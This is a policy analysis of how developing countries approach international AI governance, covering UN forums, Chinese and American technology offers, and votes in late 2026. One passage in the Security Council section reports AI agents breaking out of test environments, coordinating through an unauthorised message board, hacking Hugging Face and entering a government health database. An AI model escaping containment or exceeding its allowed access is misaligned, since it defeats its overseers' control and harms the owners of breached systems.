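In the first area, the co-chairs wrote that AI holds promise for development provided that "capacity, not access alone, is built", which is the Group's main argument. In the second, they listed the gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions, and called sustained investment and international cooperation essential. The remaining areas deal with human rights, especially children's, and the need for countries to work together.

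The co-chairs wrote of "access to relevant technologies and resources", which a subscription to a foreign service would satisfy, though it would not count as technology transfer. They also recorded a need for investment without saying who should invest. CADE, which follows digital policy for civil society groups, says the summary also includes calls for more spending on compute, data, skills and institutions. The Group persuaded the co-chairs to adopt its account of the problem, which will help it in later negotiations, but it left Geneva without a commitment from any donor.

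Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in a private policy discussion later that month saw the Global Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the global South to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what would follow.

In his closing speech, the Estonian co-chair repeated a challenge made during the meeting for governments to return in 2027 with specific commitments that have support behind them. Ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and from South Korea will chair the 2027 meeting in New York on 3 and 4 May, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. States are due to review the Global Digital Compact around the same time, so the Group can press for its preferred wording on technology in a text that governments do negotiate.

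### What southern civil society groups asked for

Two coalitions from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum (45 member organisations) and the Global South Alliance (26), wanted much more than the governments did. In a joint statement issued in the days before the Dialogue, they wrote that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations dominate global AI systems" and control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*.

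The Group of 77 has never put it that way. On 8 May it said that the countries and companies controlling AI were "mainly from the North", and five days later it spoke of "a limited number of countries and corporations". The group issues its statements jointly with China, so it can criticise concentration but cannot easily name Chinese companies as part of the problem, a constraint the coalitions do not share.

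In a joint statement quoted at length in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026), the coalitions demanded an end to "AI extractivism", their term for human rights violations, the erosion of democracy, environmental damage, and discrimination against marginalised people when public services use AI to make decisions. They also objected that AI depends on minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour from developing countries, whose people have little say in the technology. The Group of 77 shares part of this concern. On 13 May it complained that none of the four clusters covered AI's environmental harm, and asked that poorer countries not bear a disproportionate share of it.

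The coalitions also wanted to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law. Under it, all countries share a duty, but those that did more to cause a problem, or have more means to solve it, must do more. The coalitions argued that applying this to AI would require global commitments to pay for locally led infrastructure and models in the South. Such commitments would be a firmer basis for funding than the voluntary options the Group of 77 endorsed. The principle could also become awkward for China, which has called itself a developing country in climate talks but has far more compute than any of the Group of 77 countries it speaks with.

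They proposed a public computing facility, which they called a "CERN for AI", with a central hub and a network of research centres open to researchers from developing countries. UNCTAD has made a similar proposal. The coalitions also warned that open-source models often depend on privately owned systems for hosting and distribution, so users of a free Chinese or American model may still have to pay a cloud company.

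Unlike the Group, the coalitions asked for restrictions on AI. They called for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously endangers human rights, including remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. They also urged states to adopt the proposed UN treaty on transnational corporations and human rights without delay, and to ensure it covers the data and AI industries. The Group could hardly have agreed to the moratorium, since several governments in the G77, above all China, use biometric surveillance. The moratorium would apply to particular uses of AI, so a company could train a model of any size without breaching it.

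After the Dialogue, both coalitions and three others called on states, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, to commit to building technical, institutional and human rights capacity. The five coalitions also wanted the co-chairs' summary to include a set of red lines, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. Most of the proposed prohibitions again concern uses such as mass surveillance and manipulation, but one covers AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Such a ban could apply to a model's capabilities as well as its use. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence include none of these prohibitions.

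## What China and the United States offer outside a treaty

A government deciding whether to join a treaty on advanced AI will compare the treaty's benefit clauses with what it can get without accepting any limits. China offers developing countries training, models that anyone can download, and a vote in a new organisation in Shanghai. The United States offers to sell them complete AI systems. The better these offers are, the more a treaty has to add before a government will give up some of its freedom to set its own policy. However, either country could change or withdraw its offer more easily than it could a treaty obligation.

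### The Group of Friends and Chinese training

After the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, China and Zambia founded the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. In *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) listed the group's results in May: four open meetings and three workshops in China over two years, attended by nearly 200 representatives of member states. A regional workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific, held jointly with the UN Secretariat, was to follow in Zhejiang at the end of the month. Fu called for more cooperation on computing power but did not offer a specific amount.

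The Group also promotes courses that other organisations run. *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment* (Zhang, 2025) describes a five-day pilot course in Kenya for working engineers, led by the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. Gong Ke, a former president of the federation, told the Group that the organisers wanted to train more than 100,000 African engineers in ten years. With 50 engineers in a class, that would take 200 courses a year.

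In July 2026, President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). This is the largest number that China itself has promised. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, it comes to about 37 people per country, or seven a year. Thirty-seven officials could staff a small AI regulator if they were well trained, but not if each had only spent a week at a seminar.

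Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo, told the Group's May meeting that capacity building is a partnership, not a transfer, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026). Milambo wanted outside help to follow each country's own priorities. But the remark would also suit a supplier that preferred to offer courses and keep its technology, and the Group of 77 has asked for technology transfer in nearly all its statements on AI.

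### Chinese open-weight models

China's most valuable offer is its open-weight models, which countries can use without attending a meeting or joining a group. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights for anyone to adapt. This comes close to technology transfer, but a university in Lusaka that downloads a model does not receive the training data or learn how to build one from scratch. Pakistan's ambassador told the Group of Friends in 2025 that models like DeepSeek were "a key opportunity" for cooperation among developing countries.

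Chinese officials prefer to measure this offer by volume. According to China Daily, Chen Jiachang, the vice-minister of science and technology, said that open-source communities in China had produced more than 170,000 models and supported over 20 million developers. Most of these models are probably variants of far fewer base models, so the figure is a poor measure of how much choice a user has.

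A free model can still need expensive hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes. A modest national cluster of sixteen H100 chips would have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the model would not fit. A ministry with such a cluster could run smaller open models, or rent a larger machine from a cloud company and depend on that company instead.

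The supply of free models may not last either. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, explains why in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak think tank. Open weights attract users quickly, especially where cost matters more than top performance, but a company cannot charge much for a model that anyone can copy. Chinese firms have therefore made great technical progress but almost no visible profit on their models. If they stopped releasing new models openly, users would keep the versions they had but would fall behind.

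Safety is another drawback of some Chinese models. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, points to studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. A government that adopts such a model has to add its own safeguards, and few developing countries have the staff to do that.

These drawbacks matter less than they might because the models are free. Free models also make it harder to draft a treaty that restrains AI development, because a treaty that stopped developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models would take away something developing countries now get free. Its benefit clause would have to make up for that loss before it left them any better off.

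### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, although the organisation is independent of the UN.

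The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Among the African and Asian founders were Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 19 August there were 38 signatories. India chose not to join, and The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) attributes this to possible security concerns and geopolitical alignments.

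China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify it and would now work to get the organisation running, with a focus on capacity building for the global South (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month (Kazakov, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026).

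The agreement gives each member one vote on a council. Sytnik (2026), in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, reports that members are to decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority, and that the organisation may deal only with civilian uses of AI. Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, considers the design formally equal but asks whether it will turn the global South's numbers into technological strength or merely give China more room for influence.

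The organisation's technology tasks are to widen access to AI technologies and services, harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source development, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice by RCC, which coordinates communications policy among post-Soviet states. Neither this list nor the Chinese ministry's summary of the agreement mentions a duty to share technology, a fund or a limit on members' own AI.

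A vote on the council gives a small state more say than the Global Dialogue does, but only over matters the council controls. Thirty members could agree on a technical standard that suited them, but could not order Alibaba to publish a model or Huawei to lower its prices.

Little is known about how the organisation will pay for its work. Blablová thinks it mostly repackages activities that China already carries out country by country. Other Chinese-led bodies have also been cautious about money. A text on AI from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping in Eurasia, promises resources for members' AI investment projects "on a voluntary basis", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

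### The American export programme

President Donald Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Groups of companies put together complete packages of chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the government helps sell them abroad. Under the order, that help can include loans, loan guarantees and feasibility studies. A health ministry could in principle order a working diagnostic service from one supplier instead of assembling the parts itself.

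Companies liked the idea. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, three times as many as it had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November it chose the first 33 packages and invited companies to apply, from 30 November, for support with particular sales that matched known foreign demand, as Cailian Press' *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reported. The department is also setting up a National SI Center as the main gateway for these exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the American government's current term for AI.)

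Federal help remains conditional even for chosen companies, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026). The programme helps the seller first. A buyer may get a loan it could not otherwise have raised, but it has to repay the loan and pay a commercial price for the system.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June, in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the administration might simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. This is the programme's main weakness for developing countries, because companies already want to build data centres in the Gulf but would probably build one in Malawi only with a subsidy. In early December 2026, the programme was too new for anyone to know whether it would offer such subsidies.

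### Conditions on chips

Any package that contains advanced American chips is subject to American export controls. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended those controls to remote use, to stop Chinese companies and others from renting computing power abroad that they may not import. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule brings the treatment of remote access closer to existing controls on hardware shipments. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

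The owner of a data centre in a third country therefore has to consider who rents it. A Kenyan or Indonesian firm that hoped to rent spare capacity to Chinese customers might have to turn them away or do without the newest American chips. The rule could also slow the development of Chinese open models that developing countries use, if their developers train them on chips rented abroad.

Washington can loosen the conditions as well as tighten them. In July, MITSMR Middle East ran a headline that the United States had relaxed its chip curbs on the United Arab Emirates after Emirati support in the Iran conflict. Most members of the Group of 77 lack the money and military relationship that the Emirates had to offer.

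The Emirates also give their own technology aid. In November 2025 they announced a $1 billion initiative for AI projects in Africa, equal to the lower end of what Guterres wanted for the UN fund. But as long as Emirati data centres run on American chips, an African government that relied on those centres would depend on decisions in Washington as well as Abu Dhabi.

### The American argument for buying direct

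Besides objecting to duplication and international bureaucracy, American officials have a commercial reason to prefer these sales to UN schemes. The export control office says the United States is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes".

The case for buying direct has some merit, because a country that can pay will probably get a working system sooner from a company than from an international committee. By late November 2026 the American programme had 33 packages ready to sell, while the proposed UN fund had no known pledge more than a year after Guterres first described it.

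The argument is much weaker for countries that cannot pay, and the UN fund was meant for them. It also depends on buyers wanting a finished system. The Group of 77 says it wants the capacity to shape technology, and a complete package leaves the buyer fairly little to shape. Other American efforts are aimed at different customers. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

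### The two offers and the six demands

| Demand | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Talk of cooperation on compute, but no stated amount | Chips, servers and cloud services at commercial prices, under export controls |
| Skills and institutions | 5,000 training places over five years, plus workshops | Whatever training the seller includes |
| Financing | No fund; voluntary support for projects | Loans or guarantees for some sales |
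| Technology | Open weights, free to copy and adapt | Complete systems that mostly remain under the seller's control |
| Policy space | No known limits on members' own AI | Limits on who may use the chips, and pressure to keep away from Chinese institutions |
| Participation in making the rules | One vote each on the Shanghai organisation's council | None; each buyer negotiates its own contract |

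China's offer looks better on four of the six demands, mainly because China charges nothing for the models and attaches few visible conditions. The United States does better on infrastructure, which China has so far mostly talked about. Neither offers much financing, so a poor country could accept everything both offer and still be unable to pay for electricity or a team of engineers.

The two countries' offers also create different kinds of dependence. A country that runs an American model through a foreign cloud can lose the service overnight if it misses a payment, a company decides to withdraw access or the US government issues a new rule. A downloaded Chinese model cannot be cut off this way, but the country using it may gradually build its software, training and standards around Chinese products. Some American companies also publish open weights, however, and a country that buys Chinese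 cloud services is as exposed as any other cloud customer.

Predictability also affects how much each offer is worth. Blablová describes American policy as "confusing and rapidly changing" and cites the licences that the United States briefly required for foreign access to Anthropic's models. She thinks China may look like the steadier partner in this respect. A buyer planning a ten-year hospital system has good reason to consider this. However, China has not faced the same test, because it has had fewer reasons to restrict access to models that it gives away.

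### Buying influence, and playing one supplier against the other

Critics accuse both powers of buying influence. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 writes in the CEIAS collection that training officials, setting standards and convening governments gradually change what people accept as good practice. He believes China wants others to accept state control of information. Blablová expects the Shanghai organisation to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. The Indian military think tank CLAWS (2026) calls the organisation's immediate powers modest, but sees it as China's most serious attempt so far to write the rules on technology.

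China's supporters make the same accusation against Washington. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) contrasts an open, inclusive Chinese approach with an American one built on export controls. American officials are fairly open about the rivalry. David Fogel of the Commerce Department said of the export programme, "This is a race America has to win." In August, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camps.

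A recipient government might answer that two suppliers are better than one. In the Pakistani opinion article *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO*, Khalid (2026) welcomes the Shanghai agreement as a route to sovereign computing power and local cooperation. Pakistan has so far been able to praise DeepSeek, sign the agreement and press for a UN fund at the same time.

The price of models is the best evidence that recipients gain. García Herrero notes that Kimi K3 comes close to frontier quality at a fraction of Western list prices. Everyone benefits from the lower price, including India, which never joined the organisation. The United States also presents its export programme partly as a response to China, so some buyers may now receive offers that a single supplier would not have made.

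There is much less evidence that a poor country has won better terms by playing China and the United States against each other. The Emirates got easier access to chips, but they are rich and had sided with Washington in a conflict. Togo and Dominica have signed the Shanghai agreement, but nothing published shows that either power has since offered them more. Countries seem to benefit most from the competition when they have something a great power wants, such as capital, minerals or a useful location.

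If Washington does force countries to choose, leaving the Shanghai organisation would often be the sensible choice, unless the United States also demanded that they stop using Chinese models. A government that left would give up a vote and perhaps some training places, but it could still download the Chinese models, because their licences do not depend on membership. If it stayed, it might lose access to American chips, which are harder to replace.

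If a treaty on advanced AI slowed the race between China and the United States, both would have less reason to court countries such as Pakistan or Togo, and might offer them fewer training places and easy loans. A government that expected this would want the treaty to make its benefits mandatory, with amounts and dates, before it agreed to any restraint.

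## Developing countries on AI risk and restraint: the Security Council meeting and the vote of late 2026

In July 2026 the Group of 77 took no position on limits to advanced AI, but events in New York that autumn moved some of its members closer to taking one. On 23 September ministers at the Security Council discussed the loss of human control over AI, and in late November a General Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft resolution about AI governance.

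### How frontier AI reached the Security Council

France, which held the Council's rotating presidency, called the September meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Council had never met specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The meeting followed a summer of AI incidents. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. The Scientific Panel described the attack in a brief published as the Assembly's session opened. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

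Developing countries had their own reasons to worry. Many of their universities and firms download open-weight models from Hugging Face, so an attack on the platform threatens their cheapest way to get AI. A poor country might not notice an intrusion like the Australian one, since low-income countries have very few computer security response teams.

France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The Council, unlike the Assembly, can bind every UN member. In 2004 it required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, but it only invited states that could help others comply to do so. If the Council limited AI in the same way, developing countries would have to obey without first negotiating any benefits,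 and most of them would have no vote. The American veto makes this unlikely for now, but a government that hopes for benefits in return for its restraint has some reason to prefer a treaty.

Four outside experts spoke first, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting system, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing frontier AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban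 on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to check each other's commitments.

These ideas would restrict developing countries to very different degrees. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would add almost no new restrictions, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits such weapons. Licensing would affect them little at first, because few of them train models near the frontier. But a country that began training such models later would need permission under rules that others had written.

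Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, came closest to the developing countries' argument. He said the greatest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few countries and the rest of the world, and he recommended more open-source AI to spread control. More open-source AI would help with access but would be hard to combine with strict limits.

### The Democratic Republic of Congo's objection

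Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Council that developing countries must not end up as "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She said they should not simply receive standards they had not properly helped to write. She also warned against repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades. Her country has experienced those imbalances. It mines most of the world's cobalt, which battery makers need, and exports most of it for others to turn into finished products.

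Kayikwamba Wagner was making two complaints, one about rules and one about her country's position as a user of foreign technology, and a treaty could satisfy one without the other. A seat on the body that writes the standards would be easy to provide and would partly answer the first complaint, but it would do nothing about the second. Free access to a frontier model would not help with the second either, because her country would still be using foreign technology.

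She did not object to limits as such, at least in the remarks Dunya News quotes. A treaty's sponsors could take some encouragement from this if they invite countries like hers before the text is finished.

### Pakistan's condition for slowing the frontier

Pakistan said more about restraint than any other developing country whose Council speech attracted wide coverage. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that people must keep control at every stage of designing and developing AI, including control over "limiting the speed and nature of their future capabilities", according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). This position goes well beyond the Group of 77's statements, which never mention the pace of frontier development. Dar did not propose a specific cap, but the wording strongly suggests that Pakistan does not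 oppose all limits.

He added the condition that efforts to pace frontier AI development must not become a new form of gatekeeping. He warned that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back, the AI divide would widen and a safety agenda could end up excluding countries from the technology. "The risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all," Dar argued, so a handful of companies or capitals could not decide how to manage them. He wanted those decisions made in forums open to every state and under UN auspices.

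Whether a limit on training would widen the divide depends on how the drafters set it. If a treaty capped everyone at the level of today's best models and let other countries work up to it, the leaders would have to wait and the gap would probably narrow. If it instead capped new models well below that level but let the United States and China keep the ones they already had, Pakistan could never legally catch up. The second arrangement would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and which Pakistan has never signed.

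Pakistan has objected to this sort of asymmetry before. For years it has blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, because a ban on new production would leave India with a larger existing stock. A drafter who wants Pakistan to join an AI treaty should expect its diplomats to ask early what happens to models that already exist.

A supporter of strict limits could answer that a very capable system is just as dangerous whoever feels excluded, and that every extra country near the frontier makes an accident more likely. That is a fair reason to refuse Pakistan permission to train such a system, but a weaker one for letting the present leaders keep theirs without conditions, and it does not explain why Pakistan should have no say in where the limit is set.

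Dar's speech was more specific about conditions than about money or compute. He talked of bridging the AI divide and equitable access, and praised the new organisation in Shanghai that Pakistan helped to found, but Geo News reports no request for a particular sum or amount of compute. Both he and Kayikwamba Wagner put more emphasis on having a share in decisions. Ministers go to the Security Council to talk about security, so their speeches there are a poor guide to everything their countries want. Pakistan, for example, had asked for the proposed Global Fund for AI in Geneva two months earlier.

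### What the major powers said

The United States showed little openness to either request. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). At a Council debate in September 2025, Kratsios had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. President Donald Trump went further and dismissed concerns about AI's risks as a "hoax".

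China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more international cooperation, with equal weight given to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described this as a call for shared global governance. This position appeals to the Group of 77, which has always put development first, and it gives developing countries a partner in arguing that safety talks should also cover access. But it leaves open which limits, if any, China would accept on its own companies.

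Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and said international talks should be between governments and rest on consensus. France's foreign minister, by contrast, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. He said AI's capabilities should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks.

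Meanwhile, the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, had agreed on a narrow deal on AI incidents outside the Council, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Such a deal could make everyone safer, including people in countries that had no part in it. But it is also very close to what Dar was complaining about, which was a couple of governments making a decision about a risk that all countries share.

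### Calls for a pause, red lines or a treaty

In the General Debate, the annual series of speeches by world leaders, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. António Guterres opened the debate on 22 September by saying that AI was advancing faster than governments' ability to control its risks, according to Radio Okapi's *New York : « L’IA change effectivement la donne », affirme António Guterres* (2026). Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who presided, asked who designs the technology, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who answers for any harm.

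No developing country appears to have called in either chamber for a pause in frontier development or a cap on training runs, although a small state may have done so unnoticed among so many speeches. The better-known examples of support for firm rules come from other occasions. In July, Eswatini had asked for enforceable national and supranational rules, and Algeria had asked for a global agreement. Barbados, also a member of the Group of 77, called the November summit on AI safety jointly with the UN.

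Developing countries' reluctance to slow AI down may come partly from how much they expect to gain from it. Dunya News cites a World Bank claim that AI could let them achieve a century's worth of development in ten years, if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates a far smaller gain. It says AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade, and only under the right conditions.

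Neither forecast gives much reason to oppose a pause in frontier AI development. The World Bank lists power lines, internet access and skills training as the obstacles, and governments could still work on all of them under a limit on the largest training runs. A pause would matter more to developing countries if it also stopped the release of cheaper open models, or if companies responded by raising prices for their existing models.

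Developing countries have been more willing to discuss limits on military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in 2025 only five states voted against one UN resolution on the subject: the United States, Russia, Israel, Burundi and North Korea. Of the five, only Burundi and North Korea belong to the Group of 77. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but said this one risked starting down the path to "a global governance regime".

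Pakistan raised military AI again in the Council in November 2026. It said that decisions on nuclear weapons must stay strictly under human control and that today's wars were becoming testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). Pakistan borders a nuclear-armed rival with a larger economy, so it would gain from limits that slowed an arms race it might lose. It asked for no aid in return, at least in the published summary, presumably because the limits themselves would benefit it. Governments would reason the same way about frontier AI only if they came to fear the systems more than they feared missing out on them.

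### The Russian draft

Russia brought its resolution to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. Every UN member sits on the committee, and the full Assembly votes again on any text it approves. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the resolution, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). China's resolution of July 2024 had more than 140 co-sponsors.

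The draft has 13 points and leaves out military AI. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI in development, and it covers support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Vesti's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026), from Russian state television, reports that the sponsors oppose any monopoly on AI by selected states or companies and want wider access for developing countries. Dmitry Chumakov, a deputy head of Russia's UN mission, said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without other countries and corporations dictating to them.

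Most of the draft repeats what developing countries already say. Its requirement to respect human rights "throughout the life cycle" of AI systems uses wording that the United States put into the General Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024. Russia's choice of subject is odd because it had dissociated itself from the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that created the Panel and the Dialogue. Russia had also asked in September for talks based on consensus, but it put its own text to a vote in November without consensus.

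The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant and Vesti report 42. The higher figure is probably right, because it brings the total to 183, the number of countries that voted on a text about sand and dust storms at the same meeting. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December and does not appear to have voted by the 5th.

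| Country or group | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN process in advance |
| United Kingdom | Against | It lacked consensus |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
| Paraguay | Against | None reported |
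| Zambia | Abstained | No secured money for poorer countries to take part in the second Dialogue |
| Mexico | For | Supported it, but wanted respect for the mandates of the Panel and Dialogue |
| Cuba | Spoke for its aims | Developing countries need a real part in creating, using and governing AI |

The American objection may refer to open-source AI, which earlier UN texts specifically encourage, though EconoTimes does not specify the technologies. The European objection probably concerns the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, because the EU would not want Russia to settle part of the wording beforehand. Russia replied that its draft created no duplicate processes. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that the committee approved the text despite Western opposition, which is how Chumakov wanted people to see the vote, but it leaves out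 the developing countries that did not support the text.

### How developing countries divided

Russia, Belarus and Mexico are outside the Group of 77, so at most 76 of the Group's 134 members voted for the AI text. At the same meeting, 134 countries voted for a text on trade and development, so dozens of developing countries must have voted for that text but not for the one on AI.

Few of the Group's members that withheld support can have voted no, so most must have abstained or stayed away. The opponents that EconoTimes names come to 36 if all 27 EU members voted together, and other European states and American allies could account for many of the remaining 21 no votes.

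The yes vote was 38 lower than in February, when the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2. The named Western opponents and Japan, not counting the United States, have 34 votes, and most of them had probably voted for the Panel. Their switch could explain nearly all of the drop, so the lower vote does not show that developing countries had turned against the UN's work on AI.

Political alignment explains some of the split. Three of Russia's four co-sponsors are under heavy Western sanctions, and a government that depends on European aid or American security help had little to gain by joining them. Paraguay's vote also fits this pattern, since the country is close to Washington and is one of the few that still recognise Taiwan. But alignment does not explain why Zambia abstained, since it runs a UN group on AI with China.

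Zambia and Mexico both raised questions of procedure but voted differently. Mexico voted yes on the understanding that the Panel and Dialogue would keep their existing mandates. Zambia abstained because the resolution promises developing countries a bigger role without funding it, which is a fair complaint.

A country's level of AI development was the weakest predictor of its vote. Cuba, Paraguay and Zambia all have very little compute, yet Cuba argued for the draft's aims, Paraguay opposed it and Zambia abstained. Development would probably matter much more in a vote on a treaty with real limits. A cap on training runs would affect India or the United Arab Emirates long before it affected Malawi, so Malawi might accept it for a modest grant while India held out for chips, an exemption or a seat on the body that sets the threshold. The vote on the Russian draft could not show this difference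 because the draft did not call for restraint by anyone.

The vote suggests that anyone planning a treaty should not treat the Group of 77 as a bloc. The Group can agree on a list of requests, but its members ratify treaties individually, and in this vote many were willing to forgo their own requests when the sponsor or the process made them uncomfortable. Zambia's reason is the easiest to address, since a treaty's sponsors could pay for delegations to attend the talks.

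### The proposed Manchester Compact

The G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, may be the next forum to discuss both limits on AI and its benefits. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

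Burnham's main principle is very close to the one Dar put first in September, so Britain and Pakistan might agree on much of the safety text. The part on benefits is much less developed. "Beneficial use" does not directly address any of the six demands. It describes what people should do with AI, and a government could endorse it without sharing a model, a chip or any money.

The choice of forum is also awkward. Pakistan has no seat in the G20 and wants such decisions made in the UN, while Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo would be represented only through the African Union. India, Brazil and Indonesia are members and could ask Britain to add financing or technology to the compact before asking other countries to sign, but the United States, also a member, would have to accept the result.

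## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement against superintelligence

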